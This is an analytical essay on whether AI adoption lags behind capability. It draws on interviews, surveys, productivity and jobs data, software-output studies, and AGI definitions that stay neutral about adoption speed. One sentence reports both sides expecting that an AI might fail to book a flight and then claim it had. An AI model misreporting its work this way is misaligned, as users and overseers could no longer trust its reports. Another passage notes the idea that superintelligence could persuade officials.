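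Low spending doesn't prove that the models aren't capable enough, because we would also expect low spending if the models were very capable and firms were slow to use them. Patel's experience is better evidence. He told Amodei that he has spent years trying to build AI tools for tasks like picking the best clips from a transcript. The models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. Patel is an enthusiast running a small operation, and the tasks involve only text, so institutional barriers can't explain much of his failure to automate them.

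Amodei replied that there is "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast", and gave an example in which the capability is the same for everyone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is easy to set up, and a developer at a large company could in principle start using it as soon as a developer at a start-up. In practice, start-ups adopt it many months earlier. At a large company, lawyers have to review the tool, and security and compliance staff have to approve it. Executives who know little about AI have to decide whether to spend, say, $50 million on it, explain the decision to managers two levels below, and plan how to introduce the tool to 3,000 developers. Some customers want the tool so much that they take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process, but adoption still takes time.

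This is good evidence of a diffusion lag, since missing capabilities can't explain why two firms adopt the same product at different times. The lag is only months long, much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but buying a coding tool is an early step in adoption. Factory owners bought electric motors long before they rebuilt their factories, and a bank that gives its developers Claude Code has not yet changed how it lends money.

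Amodei sells AI, so we should be a little sceptical when he predicts high demand for it. His caution about buying computing power is more convincing because it could lose him business. He had a hunch that within one to three years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a vast number of AI systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it might take one or two years, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. His company, Anthropic, has to order computing power well in advance. Amodei said that if it bought enough for a trillion dollars of revenue and earned $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. So the company buys less than it would need if its revenue kept growing tenfold every year.

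Patel and Amodei disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause "a slight slowdown", and Amodei agreed that AI was not yet at the level of AGI. Both think that AI with the abilities of a human worker would spread much faster than earlier technologies, and the evidence they discussed mostly concerns how far current models fall short of those abilities.

### The boldest adopters

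Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative users of AI, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly it is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor's original normal-technology essay drew on a study of about fifty applications that predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques, largely because of safety worries.

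Alexander and colleagues think these applications belong to an earlier debate. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to hold meetings, pay a vendor, connect the software to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion just types a question. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and points to lawyers who have had to apologise to courts for citing cases that a chatbot invented. People often use AI this way without their employer's approval, and sometimes against its rules.

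The group adds that hours of use may be a poor measure of importance. An official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. Some news outlets suggested that this happened with American tariffs in April 2025, though the government denied it.

The boldest-adopter argument works well for advice, but less well for handing a whole job over to AI. A doctor can ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan without telling anyone. But she can't secretly let it see her patients, nor can her hospital secretly replace her with it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as reasons doctors won't delegate their decisions to ChatGPT. It also cites a survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. That appears to conflict with the 76% figure,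 although the surveys may have asked about different things. Even if the higher figure is right, the doctors remained responsible for the decisions.

Bold users speed up everyone else's adoption only if their rivals have to copy them or lose business. The normal-technology essay contrasts two industries. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, fell behind, and was due to close when the essay was written. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. In social media, by contrast, TikTok's reliance on recommendation algorithms pressured its competitors to rely on them more.

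Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace harm to a company. When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone knows whose car it was, but even researchers disagree about the cause when a teenager becomes depressed after months of scrolling. So we should expect bold adopters to determine how fast a technology is adopted where harm is hard to trace and nobody needs a licence. Where a company can lose its licence over one accident, boldness may delay adoption.

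Starting new companies could also avoid the trouble of reorganising old ones. Patel suggested to Amodei that if a bank or a drug company didn't want to use the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own. This is plausible for an advertising agency, which needs little more than computers and clients, but a new drug company would need laboratories, money for trials and the same approvals as its rivals. Amodei has a background in biology, but he said that Anthropic launched a coding product rather than a drug company because it had none of the resources to start one.

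Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that industry faces more barriers, especially where adoption means building robots and refitting factories. Their argument depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military, which could matter a great deal even if most of the economy changed slowly.

### Which barriers can capability remove?

Better AI would remove the barriers to diffusion that exist because current AI isn't good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that, in general, better capabilities won't overcome the barriers is therefore too sweeping. But other barriers exist because somebody has the right to refuse, or because building things takes time. More capable AI could help with these, but it couldn't remove them by itself.

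| Barrier | What more capable AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Learn a firm's procedures, operate its existing software and write missing connections | Permission to see the firm's data |
| Training | Take instructions in ordinary language, or do the whole job | Managers' decisions about what to delegate |
| Reliability | Make fewer mistakes and catch more of its own | Evidence that satisfies the people who bear the risk |
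| Legal permission | Prepare applications and gather evidence | A decision by a legislature, regulator or court |
| Physical construction | Design better factories, robots and data centres | Materials, land and time to build |
| Consent | Explain the risks and answer questions | The willingness of patients, workers, customers and voters |

Reliability is the least straightforward of these, because a system can be reliable before anyone has good reason to believe it. Epic, which supplies software to hospitals, had a sepsis predictor that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This made its predictions look good in old records, but a doctor who has prescribed antibiotics for sepsis no longer needs the warning. After failures like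 this, hospitals have good reason to want evidence from real use.

Collecting that evidence could take years. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that a system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no dangerous mistakes in *n* independent cases would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000, so the hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a dangerous mistake. At ten suitable cases a day, this will take more than eight years. If a hundred hospitals of the same size pool their results, it will take a month. Even a perfect system would need the same number of cases, so the delay depends mostly on how many hospitals take part.

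After people adopt AI, they also have to check its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 447*, considers an economy where machines can do the vast majority of tasks. It concludes that people's ability to control and benefit from such an economy would depend on how they allocated their capacity to monitor and verify the machines' work. If a lawyer has to read every contract an AI system drafts, a firm can't produce contracts faster than its lawyers can read them. The firm could use a second AI system to check the first, but its clients and insurers would have to accept that.

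Capability may weaken legal barriers indirectly, because keeping them means giving up larger benefits. Amodei thinks that regulators in rich countries find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and would make a lot of money. His example is the sale of advanced chips to China, which went ahead even though he wanted the American government to block it. But large benefits don't always bring reform, as the outdated technology in air traffic control shows.

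Alexander and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could influence officials. A forecaster who relies on this suggestion needs evidence that AI could persuade officials to change the rules, not just evidence that it is skilled at office work.

### An example: drug trials

Suppose an AI system designs a drug that prevents most heart attacks. Nobody will know that it works until someone has manufactured enough for a trial, found volunteers, given them the drug and waited. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that society will let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

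AI could still help a great deal by choosing better drugs to test. As Patel pointed out to Amodei, most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Suppose testing takes six years and one drug in ten succeeds. If AI raised that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce eight times as many useful drugs, but the first would still take six years to reach patients.

Better drugs could also make trials smaller. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. That would shorten recruitment, but regulators who wanted to know whether the drug prevented heart attacks over five years would still have to wait five years. They might accept an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, and AI might help to find one. But regulators would decide whether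 to accept it, and they would have to consider side effects that appear only after years of use.

If AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, regulators will also have more drugs to review, and Amodei worries that the approval process "will get jammed up". He argues that regulators designed the process for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects, and could simplify it for drugs with clear benefits. Kapoor and colleagues likewise think people could choose to make trials faster. Both sides therefore expect how long the lag lasts to depend partly on politics.

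Amodei thinks clinical trials will go much faster than we are used to, "but not infinitely fast". After approval, companies still have to make the drug and get it to patients. He noted that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach people, even in an emergency. The polio vaccine has existed for more than half a century, but health workers still have not eradicated the disease. He called polio the most difficult case and expects most adoption to be much easier.

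In medicine, the linking premise may be true of one effect and false of another. Drug companies could be using AI to design most of their new drugs within a few years of AI becoming able to do it. A large fall in deaths from heart disease would take longer, even if the drugs were excellent.

### How capable, and in which sectors?

The capability the forecaster originally chose, doing most office work, is too weak to make rapid adoption likely. A system could do most office tasks well and still need staff to give it the right documents, deal with exceptions and catch its worst mistakes. The joint statement uses the example of booking a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might choose a flight you don't like, but won't book one to London by accident. Both sides think that even in 2029 AI might sometimes fail to book the flight and then claim that it had. A firm can't leave a system like that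 unsupervised, however good it is on average.

For the linking premise to be plausible, AI probably has to learn an unfamiliar job about as well as a good new employee and work for long periods without supervision. Its worst mistakes must be no worse than a person's, and its total cost, including computing power, must be less than a salary. A system that met these conditions would be close to strong AGI, though it wouldn't need to match top humans at everything to replace workers in one occupation.

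With AI this capable, rapid adoption is plausible for work that people do on computers, where customers can judge the result, mistakes are easy to fix and new firms don't need a licence. Software, translation, advertising and much customer service fit this description. Firms in these fields could reorganise within a few years, and new competitors could replace those that didn't.

In medicine, law and banking, professionals could start using AI just as quickly, but replacing them would require changes to the rules about who may make decisions and who is liable for mistakes. A forecaster who expects rapid replacement needs evidence that those rules are changing. Automating construction, manufacturing and care work would also require robots. Amodei thinks robotics might lag by only another year or two, but companies would still have to manufacture the robots in huge numbers and install them.

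The lag could also vary by place. Amodei worries that economic growth might reach 50% a year in Silicon Valley and the places connected to it, while the rest of the world grows not much faster than it does now. So even if strong AGI arrived in 2032, that alone would not justify forecasting upheaval throughout society in the early 2030s. A forecaster could make a good case for upheaval at software firms in California but would need a different one for hospitals in Mississippi.

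## What does adoption up to late 2026 show?

AI has spread quickly by number of users, but much more slowly by working time saved. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) bases Anthropic's claim of unprecedented speed on the number of users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree" and add that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out.

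### Access and first use

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a chart often shared by people who think AI is spreading fast, which shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. They say these are poor comparisons because Instagram was of little use until your friends had joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription and launched with a limited catalogue. ChatGPT's growth also slowed after the first rush, apparently reaching only 200 million users a year later. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work.

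They do concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and they have a good explanation of why it feels much faster. In the 1990s, people usually heard about the internet years before they could afford it, and had time to try it at work or at a friend's house. With AI, anyone who hears about a new use can try it the same day, so they have to decide straight away whether to try it.

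AI can spread quickly when nobody has to reorganise anything first, as it has among students. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) surveyed 634 students at Middlebury College in Vermont in the winter of 2024–25 and found that 82.5% used AI for their studies, up from less than 10% before the spring of 2023. However, only 10.6% used it daily or almost daily, and 23.5% used it a few times a semester. An explicit ban lowered the share of students who said they would use AI by 39 percentage points.

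### Workers

Anthropic's figure of 40% of US employees using AI at work comes from the polling company Gallup. Contractor and Reyes cite Gallup figures for mid-2025, when 45% used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 10% used it daily.

The best updates come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 62% of adults used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024. Over the same period, use at work grew from 33% of workers to 45%. Occasional users don't explain most of the increase in work use. Poleg, who tracks the same survey, reports that the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the previous week rose from roughly three in ten in late 2024 to nearly four in ten in the second quarter of 2026.

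People who call adoption fast have a good case when it comes to individual use. Appel and colleagues note that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two. But the number of users is weak evidence of how much of their work has changed.

To find out, the economists who run the survey showed each worker the ten tasks rated most important for their occupation in a US Labor Department database. Workers said which of these tasks they performed, and those who used AI said which ones it regularly helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026. In their working paper of the same title, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report that the ranking of tasks by AI use stayed stable across survey waves, which suggests that the answers aren't just noise.

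In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But in fewer than 3% of tasks, more than half of the people doing the task used AI for it. The highest share was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. The St. Louis Fed article calls this pattern "widespread but shallow".

The survey also gives some evidence about what holds adoption back. Economists have scored occupations by how much AI could help with them, and these scores explain roughly half of the variation in use across occupations. But the scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, and only 16.8% did. The researchers point to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Among special education teachers, who have more freedom in how they work, 70.9% used AI, roughly double the predicted rate.

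Within most occupations, some people use AI and others doing much the same work do not, so capability can't be the only limit on adoption. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks than those with less, which suggests that part of the adoption lag comes from learning to use it. This part could be over in a few years.

### Hours

Narayanan's slides give an outdated estimate that people used AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Another version of the survey paper it came from, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share at 1% to 5% and estimates that AI saved 1.4% of all work hours. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog shows both measures rising steadily since then.

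According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* in the Fed's FRED database, AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the savings rose from about 39 minutes to 52 minutes in a 40-hour week. Workers estimated the savings themselves and may have overstated them.

These numbers are small, and five quarterly readings are too few to show whether the share of work hours saved by AI is growing by a steady amount or at a steady rate. The share will reach 10% around 2040 if it keeps rising by about half a percentage point a year, but in 2031 if it keeps growing by a third each year.

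### Firms

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI in a survey it runs every two weeks. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025) analysed the answers and found that overall adoption was low but increasing, and that larger firms in knowledge-intensive sectors were adopting AI faster. A year later, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms were not using AI very intensively, if at all.

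Surveys of executives are more positive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that more than half of their firms had already invested in AI. This is compatible with low use, because a firm can buy licences for everyone and still use them very little.

Some of the strongest evidence that adoption lags behind capability comes from comparing countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the workforce and in the mix of firms explained an important share of these gaps. Adoption was also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. Workers in these countries can mostly use the same chatbots, so model capabilities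 can explain little of the difference.

### Software output

We would expect to see AI's effects first in software, because developers adopted it early, the work is digital, and every change leaves a record. Two large 2026 studies of these records both found that AI made developers much more active and that people had trouble keeping up with the extra code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging it.) The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

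The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold, or by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the gain came later, as developers used it more. Two stricter methods gave smaller, statistically uncertain effects of about 14% and 18%, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

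The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company responded by letting AI do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues could not measure how useful the new code was or whether it would be hard to maintain.

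Both camps can cite this case. The company changed how it reviewed code within months, much faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to take in general. But He and colleagues regard the company as an upper bound, because it was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit what developers could spend. Even there, the gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only about 12% in older ones, and the latter was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Old code may slow firms down, much as old buildings slowed electrification.

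In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code became finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

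| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other, at 0.25. This is low. At zero, extra code would not increase output without extra human effort.

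A simplified version with two inputs shows what this means. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, and set both to 1 before AI arrives. If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives the output

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to do everything else. Better code generators can't raise output beyond that, but AI that also reviewed and released the code could. There are signs of this in the results, since autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and adding the two kinds of agent increased the gain to 30%.

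The last step is getting people to use the software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including the Apple App Store and Google Play. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Some of the gains may also be in software that companies write for themselves, which the study does not cover.

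### Productivity and growth

AI's effects are also smaller in the workplace than in experiments. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the research up to September 2025. AI raised productivity by about 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments. In Denmark, the economic effects on workers were smaller than 1%. One reason is that more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks.

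Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on overall U.S. productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup stems mostly from causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* likewise argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

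Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He used the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy and assumed that the US imports 75% of the equipment and buildings, which makes the effect small because imports don't add to GDP. These figures measure spending on AI rather than use of it, though they are sometimes cited as evidence about AI's impact. For example, builders would have earned the same wages if the data centres had stood empty. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large".

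In an interview reported by the Chinese news outlet Yicai (Feng, 2026), Furman gave a rough estimate of AI's contribution to US labour productivity. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total, and he thinks AI may account for about half a percentage point of that. The contribution would be about four times as large if workers had turned all the time they say AI saves them into extra output. Workers may overestimate the savings or spend the time on something else, and some of the benefits may not show up in the statistics.

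Furman expects more to come. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well and have gained a lot from it, while most have not really started. Others are less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI. He predicts that productivity growth will settle at around 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that he sees no AI miracle in the figures.

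### Jobs

Call centres are a good place to look for job losses, because customers can often judge the answers themselves and nobody needs a licence to give them. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without such a fall, and the latest fall is the steepest.

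The timing alone does not prove that AI is responsible, but a comparison by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT's launch, it stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing. Many of the workers who leave call centres are worse off. Half of those who move go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

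The Philippines, however, is still adding outsourcing jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. That number includes IT and other office services, so it can grow even if call-centre employment does not. The country may also be taking work from richer countries, where the global decline began.

A 5.3% fall in almost three years is slow for an occupation that many people expected chatbots to replace. Freelance work has changed faster. In a review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% on online labour markets. A customer who wants a leaflet translated can switch to AI without a compliance review. They also report that US companies adopting AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, but research in Denmark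 found no comparable effect.

### What AI could do by then

Capability has grown much faster than any of these measures of use. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

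The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, whereas the share of work hours saved rose by only a third in a year. This comparison exaggerates the gap, partly because a score that starts close to zero can multiply easily. The latest figures on hours also come from early 2026, before any of the models with the highest scores came out.

A score of 41.3% also means the agent fails on most projects. A client who gave it ten would get about four good results, but would have to check all ten to find them and then pay someone to do the rest. Missing capabilities therefore explain some of the slow adoption, as Patel argues.

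AI has advanced just as quickly in mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Carollo and colleagues also cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, as an example of AI speeding up research.

### How the forecasts have done

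In their joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors predicted that in early 2029 AI systems would probably still "not be able to independently discover new science". If mathematics counts as science, that forecast failed within about a year. The statement defines neither "independently" nor "science", so someone could still defend the forecast by saying that people chose the problems and ran the systems, or that science means experiments. But few people reading it in November 2025 would have expected AI to solve problems this famous by the end of 2026.

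Both camps made this mistake, but it affects them differently. The *AI 2027* team only barely agreed with the forecast, and faster progress brings the world closer to their scenario. They had recently moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, and the 2026 results are a reason to move them earlier again. Those results don't establish that strong AGI is near, because a system can be excellent at mathematical proofs and still be unable to learn an ordinary job.

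The 2026 results bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will have to learn many skills slowly from the real world, though they do not count against their forecast of slow adoption. The proofs are a weak test of the claim, since a computer can check a proof without contact with the real world. The Remote Labor Index is a better test because it uses work that clients wanted. Scores on it rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which should make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident that the learning must be so slow, although freelance projects leave out much of what an employee learns on the job.

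The statement's other capability forecast looks more accurate. Both sides thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. Astra has already scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the help of an adapter. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such scores would not mean AI could do the corresponding jobs, and the small number of extra software releases suggests they were right.

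Their forecast of gradual diffusion has also held up well. People still do most jobs, and the effects on productivity are hard to find. But this does not favour their view over *AI 2027*, which also predicted gradual diffusion until strong AGI exists. Slow adoption so far is evidence mainly against the view that the chatbots of 2023 would transform the economy within a couple of years.

### Can we extrapolate to more capable systems?

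To measure an adoption lag, we need to know when the capability first existed. Chatbots have been able to answer simple customer questions since about 2023, so the call-centre figures are some evidence of how far adoption gets in three years. For projects that only Fable 5.2 can complete, too little time has passed to measure a lag. If nobody has reorganised a design agency around such a system by December 2026, that is no evidence that doing so will take decades.

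Better models could ease the bottleneck in software. If AI-written code became reliable enough, companies would need fewer people to review it, and releases might catch up with commits. Differences in management between American and European firms could persist, but a system that did a whole job might depend less on managers encouraging their staff to use it.

No firm has had a system that can learn an unfamiliar job and work unsupervised for months, so none of the studies covers one. The claim that such a system would remove most barriers to its own adoption is untested. The existing data don't support the claim, but they aren't strong evidence against it either.

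The next few readings of the hours series will be more informative because they will reflect use of the models released in late 2026. If time savings follow either trend above, they will be between 3% and 4% of work hours at the end of 2027. A figure of 8% would mean that adoption had sped up sharply after the models improved, which would be hard to reconcile with a lag of decades. If the figure were still 3% when agents could complete nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, missing capabilities would no longer be a good explanation for slow adoption.

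## How can a definition stay neutral about the speed of adoption?

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on what the imaginary office system can do, how often it makes mistakes, and what it costs to run. Ana expects offices to reorganise around it within three years, and Ben expects them to take thirty. A definition is neutral about the speed of adoption if Ana and Ben can still agree on whether the system meets it.

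A definition passes this test if nothing offices do after the system's release could change whether the system qualifies. Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages clause passes, because a system that can do the work at the right cost qualifies even if nobody uses it. His rough definition fails, because it depends on whether the system sets off a transition. Ana and Ben can agree that it hasn't done so yet, but they would have to settle their argument about offices before they could agree on whether it will have done so in ten years.

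Conditional-effect definitions can stay neutral about the speed of adoption, because Ben can suppose that offices use the system widely without expecting them to do so soon. But they are neutral only if they state the conditions of deployment, including how long people have had to adapt.

Neutrality alone doesn't make a definition worth having. Ana and Ben could also agree on a definition that classified AI systems by file size.

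### "Think feasibility, not adoption"

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, tries to keep adoption out of its surveys of AI researchers by telling respondents to ignore it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered.

Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

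Neither milestone requires an employer to use the machines, so both definitions are neutral about the speed of adoption. The forecasts for them were decades apart, even though the milestones look nearly equivalent, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

| | All tasks (high-level machine intelligence) | All occupations (full automation of labor) |
|---|---|---|
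| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years, much later than their date for all tasks.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One of their suggestions is that some people took the occupations question to be about adoption, despite its wording. Even so, the gap does not show that AI researchers expect an adoption lag of 69 years, because a single lag would delay every date by the same amount, and the 10% dates are only ten years apart. The pattern could arise if respondents expected very different lags, but there are other explanations. Before the occupations question, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail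 salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have had physical work in mind when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks.

The way a survey question is asked can change the forecast dates a lot, even when the difference in wording has nothing to do with adoption. Respondents who named the year by which all tasks would have a given chance of being feasible put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave the chance for particular years put it 34 years away.

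Later readers can also misread a carefully worded definition as including adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the full-automation estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instruction. A better survey might ask each person when machines will be able to do an occupation and when employers will have handed most of that work to machines. The difference between the two answers would be the lag that person expects.

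We can check feasibility forecasts without waiting for adoption. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Less than three years after the survey, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. The conjecture was not a Millennium Prize problem, but it was long-standing, so its disproof suggests that respondents were too cautious about mathematics.

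*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, uses a more exact threshold. Machines must be able to do more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in an existing occupational database better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The fixed year stops the target from moving as jobs change. But respondents had to ignore tasks that law or culture restricts to humans. Taken literally, a new law reserving loan approvals for people would remove that task from the test, which could make the threshold easier to meet without any change in the machines.

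### Potential, not deployment

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a similar rule, that a system should count as AGI if it demonstrably can do the required tasks. The paper criticises definitions based on economic value, including OpenAI's, for implying that somebody must deploy the system. Legal, ethical or social obstacles might prevent a technically capable system from ever producing that value.

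Their framework grades systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. "Competent AGI" must reach the Competent level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Ana and Ben could agree on a system's grade, so the framework passes the test.

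But in a table caption, Morris and colleagues add that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". This is a cautious version of the linking premise, and nothing in the definition supports it. Readers can accept the definition and reject the caption, but they may not notice that the two are separate claims when they appear together.

Morris and colleagues also give an example that makes "potential" harder to define. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but say it may be only Competent in practice because most users find it too hard to write prompts that get the best out of it. The rating doesn't depend on adoption if capability means what a skilled operator can get from the system. But if it means what an ordinary user can get, the rating will rise as people learn to write prompts, which is part of diffusion, even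 though the software hasn't changed. A neutral definition therefore has to specify who is operating the system.

They want benchmarks to be "ecologically valid", meaning that the tasks resemble real ones that people value and the scores approximate performance in actual use. This is in tension with the rule about potential, because the closer a test comes to actual use, the more its results depend on users and workplaces. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, requires only that a system have the potential to substitute for labour, but it also requires the tasks used to establish that potential to be ecologically valid.

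### What does "readily" assume?

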